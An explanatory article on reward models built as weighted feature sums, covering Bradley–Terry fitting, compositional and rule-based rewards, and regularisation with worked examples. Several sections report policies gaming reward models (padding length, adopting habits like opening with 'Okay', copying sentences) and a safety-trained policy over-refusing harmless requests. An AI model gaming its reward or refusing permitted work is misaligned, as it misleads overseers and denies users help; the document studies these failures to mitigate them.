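# Reward models built from weighted features: how they are fitted to human preferences and how they are gamed

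## What a reward model is, and what its features and weights are

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number, or score, that estimates how good a person would find the response. Chatbot developers use these scores late in development, after the language model has learned to predict text. They sample responses and score them, then either keep the best one or adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here an action is a whole response.

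Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number computed from the prompt and the response, such as the word count, or 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each feature is multiplied by its weight, and the products are added to give the score. People may choose the features, ask another language model to grade them, or have a neural network learn them.

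### Why developers train on a learned score

A language model that has had only its first training continues text, regardless of what the reader wanted. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base produces after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush and continues with state governors, an executive order and fragments of a search page. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, answers with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

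Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on answers that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of this imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a slightly wrong synonym, and it pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, counts the wording a summary shares with a reference, and it tracks human judgement badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives politeness, tone and creativity as examples of qualities that have no reference answer to copy. It adds that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

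*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argued that paying people to judge every response during training would be too expensive, because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The paper's solution was to fit a function to a limited number of human comparisons and use it to judge the rest.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contract labellers wrote demonstration answers, which gave the policy its starting point. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt the labeller preferred. The team fitted a reward model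 to these pairs, then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels to move the policy towards responses that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The people whose preferences a reward model is fitted to do not always agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models fitted to some of the labellers' choices predicted the response that the other labellers preferred in about 70% of cases. The score is therefore a proxy reward, an estimate based on one hired group's choices, and it can differ from the true reward, which is the quality that people actually want.

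### The linear score and the Bradley–Terry formula

Write x for the prompt, y for the response, φ(x,y) for the list of features and w for the list of weights. The linear score is

r(x,y) = w · φ(x,y) = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + …

Suppose a reward model has only two features. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its weight is 2.0. Length is the number of words divided by 100, and its weight is 0.4. Three answers to the same question then score as follows.

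| Answer | Correctness | Length (hundreds of words) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1 | 1 | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong, 400 words | 0 | 4 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |
| Wrong, padded to 700 words | 0 | 7 | 0 + 2.8 = 2.8 |

To connect scores with human choices, most work on reward models relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

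P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and large differences give values near 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. The correct answer in the table leads the 400-word wrong one by 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer it with probability 0.69. Padding makes the wrong answer longer but no better, yet the correct answer now trails it by 0.4 and the probability drops to 0.40.

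The ratio of the weights explains the reversal. Correctness adds 2.0 to the score, as do 500 extra words at 0.4 per hundred, so the wrong answer ties with the correct one at 600 words and scores higher beyond that. A small weight on length may describe labellers' preferences well enough among answers of ordinary length, where the longer one often contains more information, but the formula applies the same rate at any length.

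A score has meaning only relative to other scores. If every response gained ten points, the differences between scores and the predicted probabilities would stay the same. Students can check this in Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a classroom program with a linear score over a few features. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling both weights keeps the three answers in the same order but raises the predicted probability of 0.69 to 0.83, because larger differences mean more reliable choices in the Bradley–Terry model. The overall size of the weights is irrelevant only when labellers never err. Shi and Knox (2026) work in that setting in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, where only the ratios between the weights matter.

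Labellers make mistakes, sometimes on easy cases. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in scores grows, which Christiano and colleagues thought unrealistic. They assumed instead that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability could exceed 0.95.

### Putting the score to use: best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With the three answers in the table as the samples, best-of-3 would return the padded wrong answer.

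Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that it produces high-scoring responses without a search. The usual algorithm in the early systems was proximal policy optimisation, which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in many small steps. If the policy is trained only to maximise the score, it can drift far from the text the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore track how far it has moved from the starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over the new policy's responses, where p is a response's probability under the new policy and q is its probability under the starting policy. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy no longer writes responses that made up half of the starting policy's output by probability, and keeps the rest in the old proportions, the divergence is log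 2, or about 0.69.

Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses by a known amount. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. The selected response beats a single fresh response on the score used for selection with probability n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4, though people may not prefer it at the same rate.

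In reinforcement learning the divergence usually enters as a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy at the start, and β sets the price of moving away. They give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it holds the responses near those the reward model saw in training. The policy that does best under this objective has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues derive. It multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r(x,y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The padded wrong answer scores 0.4 above the correct one, so with β = 1 it becomes about 1.5 times as likely relative to the correct answer as it was at the start. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 55. A strict penalty slows the exploitation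 of a bad weight, but the direction of travel is the same.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy's probability ratios in place of the score.

### Where the weighted sum came from

Linear rewards were used before chatbots existed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and for large problems they wrote the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features. They also ran into a problem that the field still faces, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

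*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and a preference for the middle lane, among other things. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights. In their method, a learner watches an expert and matches the expert's average features. Because the reward is linear, a policy's average reward is the weights times its average features, so a learner that matches those averages does as well as the expert whatever the true weights are. The same arithmetic applies to language models. In the two-feature example, a policy that answers correctly 60% of the time and averages 250 words has an average reward of 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2. It can gain another 0.2 by raising its accuracy to 70% or by writing 50 more words.

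Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations, using a neural network instead of hand-coded features. Earlier work on learning from preferences had often assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers supplied, but nobody had a list of such features for Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

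*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Training with 5,000 comparisons gave good results for continuing a passage in a positive or descriptive style. For summaries the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the models copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers rated these summaries very highly, and the researchers suspected the models were exploiting the labellers' reliance on simple rules of thumb.

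Neural reward models still use a weighted sum. The usual one ends in a linear layer whose features are the network's hidden state, the activations it computes for the text. There are thousands of these features, and they have no names. Shi and Knox collect several reasons for designers who want to know what they are rewarding to choose a short list of named features instead. A person can read the weights, and fitting them is tractable because each comparison divides the space of possible weights along a straight boundary and rules out one side. For example, a labeller who reliably prefers a correct 100-word answer to a wrong 700-word one has shown that correctness is worth more than 600 extra words, which excludes the weights 2.0 and 0.4.

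Requiring the reward to be linear in the features is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. Shi and Knox take this point from Ng and Russell. If the length feature stopped counting at 300 words, for example, both wrong answers in the table would score 1.2, though the designer would have to think of adding that cap.

Recent work uses linear weights both alone and alongside neural representations. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits the weights to comparisons between pairs that differ in at most two features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds four named features to a neural representation of the text: length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response.

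Developers now use automatic checks alongside learned scores. In mathematics and programming, they can often test an answer directly, and Lambert treats reinforcement learning on such tests as a separate stage from training on human preferences. These tests determine whether an answer is right, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, they don't determine whether style, consistency or length should also earn reward, or how much. For open-ended tasks, where no such test exists, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria. A language model checks the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a single score.

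## Features chosen by people and scored one at a time

People who choose the features of a reward model must also choose how a computer will turn each one into a number. Ordinary code is enough for some features, such as word count or the measure of lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). For AI agents, which act through software tools, code can also check the record of tool calls. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, compares its own method with a reward built partly from such checks: whether the agent called any tool, and whether every tool it called was on a list of safe ones.

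Programs that check a mathematical answer or a required format belong to the same family. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the term "rule-based rewards" for these automatic tests, which became prominent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI used the same term in 2024 for a different method, in which a language model answers yes/no questions about each response.

Other features come from a classifier, a model trained to make one kind of judgement. A typical example is the toxicity score, one of the four named features in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. Adding all four features improved the predictions of the paper's model much more than adding any one of them. A second comparison method in *RUBAS* multiplies a safety model's output, +1 or −1, by a score for completing the task, so that finishing a dangerous task counts against the agent.

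Designers use a general language model as a grader for qualities that neither code nor an existing classifier can measure. They give it the prompt, the response and a question about the quality, and it returns a score. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* used GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Adding a feature this way requires one more sentence of instructions and no training data. However, the grader uses extra computation for every response, and any mistakes it makes go into the score.

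### Compositional preference models

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from fourteen features. Thirteen come from questions they wrote for a grader, and the fourteenth is the number of tokens in the response. Eight of the questions concern merits: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and sufficient detail. The other five concern faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences.

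Each question has its own prompt, which describes the two ends of a scale from 1 to 10. The grader reads the exchange and returns a single number. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct". The scales for faults run the same way, so a 10 for bias means the response is not biased at all. The team tried two graders, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

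Raw scores are hard to compare. Lengths run into the hundreds while grades stop at 10, and a grader may give nearly every response an 8 for readability but vary its factuality scores widely. Go and colleagues therefore standardised each feature by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. For every feature, a value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average.

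The last step uses logistic regression to fit one weight per feature. For each preference pair, it subtracts one response's feature values from the other's and predicts the human choice from the differences. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score. A penalty on large weights reduces reliance on features that add little to the prediction.

One of the paper's examples shows the arithmetic. A user asks what Java programming can create. One response explains in a sentence that Java is a language for writing computer applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". The paper gives GPT-3.5's standardised scores for each response on five features, along with the fitted weights.

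| Feature | Sentence | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | −0.57 | 2.26 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers context | 2.12 | −0.24 | 2.36 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93. From these five features alone, the model predicts a 0.72 probability that a labeller will choose the sentence. Helpfulness has a larger weight than factuality, but factuality accounts for nearly half of the total because the two responses differ much more in factuality.

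### How the compositional models performed

Go and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a collection of replies to online posts. For comparison, they trained a standard neural reward model on the same data by fine-tuning the same Flan-T5-XL network to output a score directly.

Their first experiment tested how much a reward model depends on the particular comparisons it was fitted on. They fitted two models of each kind on separate halves of the data, with 10,000 comparisons in each half. The first model picked the best of up to 256 responses, and the second model scored that pick. If the first model had chosen a response because of a quirk in its half of the data, the second would score it lower. The two scores stayed close for the compositional models but diverged for the standard ones. About 500 comparisons were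 enough to make the compositional models consistent.

A model with only fourteen weights has little room to memorise noise. But the two halves shared the same features and the same grader, so the experiment could not detect mistakes that both models inherited and agreed on. For example, the grader, GPT-3.5, gave an above-average factuality score to a reply that attributed the *Mona Lisa* to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" of the late 18th century.

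In the next experiment, Go and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model trained on a larger dataset as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label the preferred response in each training pair, then fitted new reward models, the proxies, to those labels. They used each proxy for best-of-n selection and scored the responses it selected with the gold model. As n grew, the proxy's score diverged from the gold score for every kind of model, but the gap appeared later and stayed smaller for the compositional ones.

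The rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores is 1 if they always rise together as n grows, and 0 if they are unrelated. On HH-RLHF, it was 0.926 for the compositional model with the Flan-T5 grader and 0.665 for the standard model. On SHP, it was 0.928 and 0.057 respectively. The GPT-3.5 version reached 0.997 on HH-RLHF and 0.981 on SHP, but the team could afford to run it only up to n = 16, where selection is unlikely to do much damage.

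In the final comparison, a smaller Flan-T5 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and each reward model picked one. Anthropic's Claude 2 then compared the pick with a response drawn at random from the same 16. The table gives the share of comparisons that each reward model's picks won.

| Reward model making the selection | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 grader | 0.810 | 0.672 |
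| Compositional, Flan-T5 grader | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, same data | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Standard, trained on larger datasets | 0.829 | 0.619 |

On HH-RLHF, the compositional models beat the standard model trained on the same data by a wide margin. On SHP, the Flan-T5 version and the standard model are too close to tell apart, since the standard errors are around 0.04. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run. No people judged these responses, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

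Results in the appendix weaken the case that the improvement came from splitting the judgement into many features. With the Flan-T5 grader, using the helpfulness question alone gave a win rate of 0.707, compared with 0.754 for six features and 0.742 for all fourteen. These differences are about as large as the standard errors. Most of the improvement over the standard model's 0.588 therefore came from asking a pretrained language model one broad question. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the standard model to learn well, which is consistent with the 0.829 win rate of a reward model trained on more data.

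The fitted weights are hard to interpret. Helpfulness had the largest weight, 0.246, when GPT-3.5 was the grader, but its weight was 0.037 with Flan-T5. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with one grader and −0.120 with the other. Most of the features are correlated, so a fit can move weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that labellers disliked readable answers.

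Named features are more useful for tracking how selection changes the responses. As n increased, the chosen responses gained more in detail and attention to context than in readability, so a developer could see which features were driving the score up.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses graded features to control how a chatbot refuses. When the OpenAI team had people rank responses to messages about self-harm, some labellers preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference means writing new instructions and often collecting the data again, so the team wanted to write down the desired behaviour and have a grader apply it.

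They began with a policy that assigns each request one of three response types. A hard refusal, for instance to a request for criminal advice, should contain a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who asks about methods of self-harm, should acknowledge the person's distress and encourage them to seek help. The third type, compliance, is for harmless requests, including those that merely mention a dangerous subject.

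The team then broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". In the team's experience, language models classified these narrow statements more accurately than they rated a response against a whole policy. The grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and the feature is the probability it assigns to yes.

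Five more features give the probability that the response as a whole belongs to each of five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". The system computes each probability by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, then rescales the five results to add up to one. If the grader gives 0.9 to an apology and 0.9 to a refusal, their product is 0.81, which is high only because both are likely to be present. A linear score can therefore reward an apology that accompanies a refusal without rewarding every apology. Including these five, there are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

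The team fitted the weights to ranked responses that they generated automatically. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a language model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones (for example, preachy or illogical) and one response containing the forbidden material. The policy determines the ranking, so nobody had to compare the responses. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the wording of the grader's instructions.

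The weighted sum is added to the score of an existing reward model, R_rm, which the team had trained only on judgements of helpfulness:

R_total(x,y) = R_rm(x,y) + w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + …

The weights minimise the average of a hinge loss over pairs of ranked responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response))

If the better response scores 3.0 and the worse one 2.4, the loss is 0.4. Once the better response leads by at least 1, the loss is zero and that pair no longer affects the weights. Because the loss uses the total reward, fitting also adjusts the weights to offset the helpfulness model where it favours the wrong response. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team had about 6,700 prompts but found that roughly 300 per category were enough to reduce ranking errors to a low level.

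### Grader accuracy

The quality of the grader mattered more than the amount of fitting data. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. Accuracy in the table below is each grader's agreement with human labels, averaged over all the propositions. The last three columns show how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
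|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes/no questions, yet the total reward ranked hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time. One likely reason is that the fit can still use a consistently wrong answer by giving it a negative weight. This helped much less with harmless requests. Policies trained with the smaller graders refused more of the requests they should have answered.

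Averages also hide large differences between questions, so a designer has to check each feature separately. The small grader recognised a statement of refusal 94% of the time, but the medium one did so only 29% of the time. Even the largest grader was right 83% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request, compared with 99.6% of the time about threatening language.

### Safety against over-refusal

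Mu and colleagues compared three policies. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts, and the third used the rule-based reward in place of those rankings. Researchers on the team labelled the responses to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that called for a refusal, without knowing which policy had written each response.

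| Policy | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a policy that does badly on either gets a low score. Training on human safety data produced the safest policy, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The policy trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals.

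The policy trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and the one with no safety training scored 95.8, a small difference given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap was clearer on a harder set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in training, judged 95.2% of responses safe with rule-based rewards, 85.7% without safety training, and 98.8% with human safety data.

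The first version of the human-data policy refused every harmless request in the team's evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. To make the comparison fair, the team added more of these examples by hand and retrained. A rule-based reward avoids this failure because it penalises every unnecessary refusal the policy produces.

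The team also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplying them all by ten. With a medium-sized policy, these larger weights raised the share of safe responses from 94.5% with the fitted weights to 98.6%, but lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 93.7% to 87.7%. (Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, but its text makes clear which figure is which.) The developer still has to choose how much weight to give the rules relative to helpfulness.

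### Wrong grades and missing features

Both systems predate 2025, and today's graders are much stronger than GPT-3.5. The closest successors from 2025 and 2026 change the design instead of repeating the original experiments, so each system's results above still come from a single team. The successors also test the two main weaknesses of chosen features, that the grader can be wrong and that the list can be incomplete.

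Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, replaced fitted weights with eight fixed rules. A grader, Llama 3.3 70B, records attributes such as the topic of a request and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. The rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response, and anyone can retrace the verdict. Lyu and Rahmani compared the grader's attributes for 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. Among the prompts it managed to grade, its accuracy ranged from 76% for step-by-step instructions to 100% for fictional framing, though only 12 of those prompts used fictional framing.

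In all 43 of its errors about step-by-step instructions, it labeled a prompt as requesting them when people did not. Under the rules, that mistake can change the verdict on an informative answer to a student's question about a sensitive topic from the best, helpful compliance, to the worst, harmful compliance. More preference data would not help, because the error occurs before the rules apply.

The grader also failed to grade eight prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It answered them with a refusal or a message of support instead. Mu and colleagues had avoided this kind of problem by using a grader trained only to be helpful, which they found identified disallowed content more precisely.

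Measuring the features more accurately does not always improve the final prediction. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict ten named qualities from labels supplied by GPT-4o, then combined the qualities in a weighted sum. The network's predictions of these qualities improved faster when the researchers chose which labels to request than when labels were picked at random, but its accuracy in predicting which response was preferred stayed about the same.

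A feature the designer forgot is harder to notice than a wrong grade, because the score has no entry for it. Fitting may also put the missing feature's weight on a correlated one. If correctness is missing and correct answers in the data tend to be longer, the weight on length will grow.

Go and colleagues proposed that language models might find the features as well as score them, and later systems do so. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has a language model compare items and give its reasons, groups the reasons into shared features, and splits the overall score into a sum over those features.

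Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a sample of 256 preference pairs, had it reason about why one response was better, and extracted general rules from the reasoning. A smaller model then checks which rules a response satisfies. The method adds the fraction satisfied, counting every rule equally, to the score of a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of GPT-4 and corrects for length, the resulting policy won 21.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% for the best alternative. The win rate fell to 14.5% without the rescaling of the rule score, and to 16.5% without an instruction to demand concise answers. The researchers had added that instruction themselves, so the improvement did not come from the extracted rules alone.

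Wang and Xiong also asked their grader the same yes/no questions 100 times with random sampling. On average, about 83% of its answers matched its majority answer. They call this a high degree of consistency, though random guessing would match its own majority a little over 50% of the time.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of undesirable habits that can grow during training. The method starts with a neural reward model's score and subtracts 0.5 for each listed habit that a grader finds in a response. Every five training steps, a larger language model reads a sample of high- and low-scoring responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one to the list.

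In the counselling experiment, a policy trained on the reward model alone began about 60% of its replies to patients with "Okay", up from almost none. With the growing list of penalties, the share rose in the same way until a penalty for that habit took effect. On an outside benchmark of counselling quality, the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39, while the one trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

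Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 preference pairs in which the worse response showed one of the habits they had found, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the new policy developed mostly different habits.

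## Fitting the weights to human comparisons

Once developers have features and preference pairs, they usually fit the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the labellers' choices most probable. For a linear score, this is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Such reward models therefore share its convenient mathematics and its familiar problems with correlated and missing variables.

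### The likelihood and one step of the fit

For pair i, let Δᵢ be the features of the response the labeller preferred minus the features of the other response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weights w give that choice a probability of pᵢ = σ(w · Δᵢ). If labellers choose independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

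L(w) = −Σᵢ log σ(w · Δᵢ)

As Liu and colleagues note, this is a logistic regression on feature differences, the method behind the compositional preference models.

A fitting program starts from some initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

−∇L(w) = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) Δᵢ

Each pair pushes the weights towards the features of the preferred response. The size of the push is 1 − pᵢ, the probability that the current weights assigned to the response the labeller rejected. The weights therefore hardly move if they already assigned a high probability to the labeller's choice, but move a lot if they assigned it a low one.

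Suppose a labeller prefers the correct 100-word answer to the wrong 700-word one. Then Δ = (1, −6), and the earlier weights of 2.0 for correctness and 0.4 per hundred words give p = 0.40. With a step size of 0.01, the update adds 0.01 × 0.60 × (1, −6) to the weights, which become 2.006 and 0.364. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice rises to 0.46. The length weight changes six times as much as the correctness weight because the answers differ by six units of length and only one of correctness.

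The loss is also convex, because its curvature in any direction v is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v · Δᵢ)², a sum of terms that cannot be negative. If no small change to the weights lowers the loss, then no other weights give a lower loss. This is guaranteed only while the features stay fixed.

### A fit worked by hand

Suppose labellers compare 200 pairs of answers. In 100 pairs, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, but both are the same length. Labellers prefer the correct answer in 88 of these pairs. In the other 100 pairs, the answers are equally correct but one is 100 words longer, and labellers prefer the longer answer in 60.

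No pair varies both features, so each weight has its own equation. For correctness, the gradient is zero when 100σ(w₁) = 88. Inverting the logistic function gives the logarithm of the odds:

w₁ = ln(88/12) = 1.99

w₂ = ln(60/40) = 0.41

The curvature determines how precise these estimates are. The standard error of each weight is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.20 for length and 0.31 for correctness. A 95% interval for the length weight runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, so a hundred comparisons barely establish that labellers prefer longer answers. Based on the ratio of the weights, a correct answer is worth about 490 extra words, with a standard error of about 260 words. Halving these errors would take four times as many comparisons.

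### What comparisons leave undetermined

Now suppose that the correct answer in every pair is also 100 words longer than the wrong one, and that it wins 92 times out of 100. Every pair then has Δ = (1, 1), so the data determine only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = ln(92/8) = 2.44. The table shows four ways of dividing that sum. All four fit the data equally well but give different predictions for a pair unlike any in the data.

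| Correctness weight | Length weight (per 100 words) | Predicted win rate in the data | Predicted chance that a correct 100-word answer beats a wrong 700-word one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.99 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 2.44 | 0.92 | below 0.001 |

To choose between these rows, the developer needs pairs in which the two features do not vary together, since even a million more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

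Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) explains that this zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses in every pair, so the data contain no information about its weight.

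Human comparisons do not set a zero point for the scores. This does no harm when the scores are used only to choose among responses to one prompt. However, a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof does not show that the poem is better, and a developer who discards every response scoring below a fixed threshold is relying on an arbitrary zero point.

### How regularisation divides the credit

Real features seldom coincide exactly, but many rise and fall together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human preferences track features such as length and agreement with the user's beliefs, which are not quality itself but carry some signal about it. When two features nearly coincide, the data determine their combined weight well but leave its division between them uncertain, as with readability in the compositional preference models.

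Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, most commonly (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …), where λ sets its strength. In the example where only the sum of the weights is known, every row of the table fits the data equally well, so the penalty determines how the sum is divided. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, so each is about 1.22. Length therefore gets half the total weight, although nothing in the data shows that labellers cared about length.

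The result also depends on the units. If the developer measures length in single words, each pair has Δ = (1, 100), and the smallest weights that produce a difference of 2.44 are 0.024 per word and almost nothing on correctness. If the developer measures length in thousands of words, nearly all of the score difference comes from correctness. Each feature's share of the score difference is proportional to the square of its numerical difference. Standardising the features before fitting, as Go and colleagues did, removes the dependence on units, but the resulting equal split is still a convention.

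By contrast, a penalty on absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|, is the same for every split that avoids negative weights when the features have equal units. When the units are unequal, it puts all the weight on the feature with the larger numbers.

Regularisation also keeps the weights finite. If the correct answer had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as w₁ grew, and the best weight would be infinite. Adding the penalty w₁²/2 brings the best weight down to about 3.4.

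### Features missing from the list

Leaving out a feature distorts the weights of the others. Suppose the true weights are 2.0 for correctness and 0.4 for each 100 words of length, but the developer records only length. One response in each pair is 100 words longer. In half the pairs it is also the only correct one, and in the rest both are equally correct. The longer response wins 92% of the comparisons in the first half and 60% in the second, or 75.8% overall. The fitted length weight is therefore ln(0.758/0.242), about 1.14. This is nearly three times its true value because it includes part of the effect of correctness.

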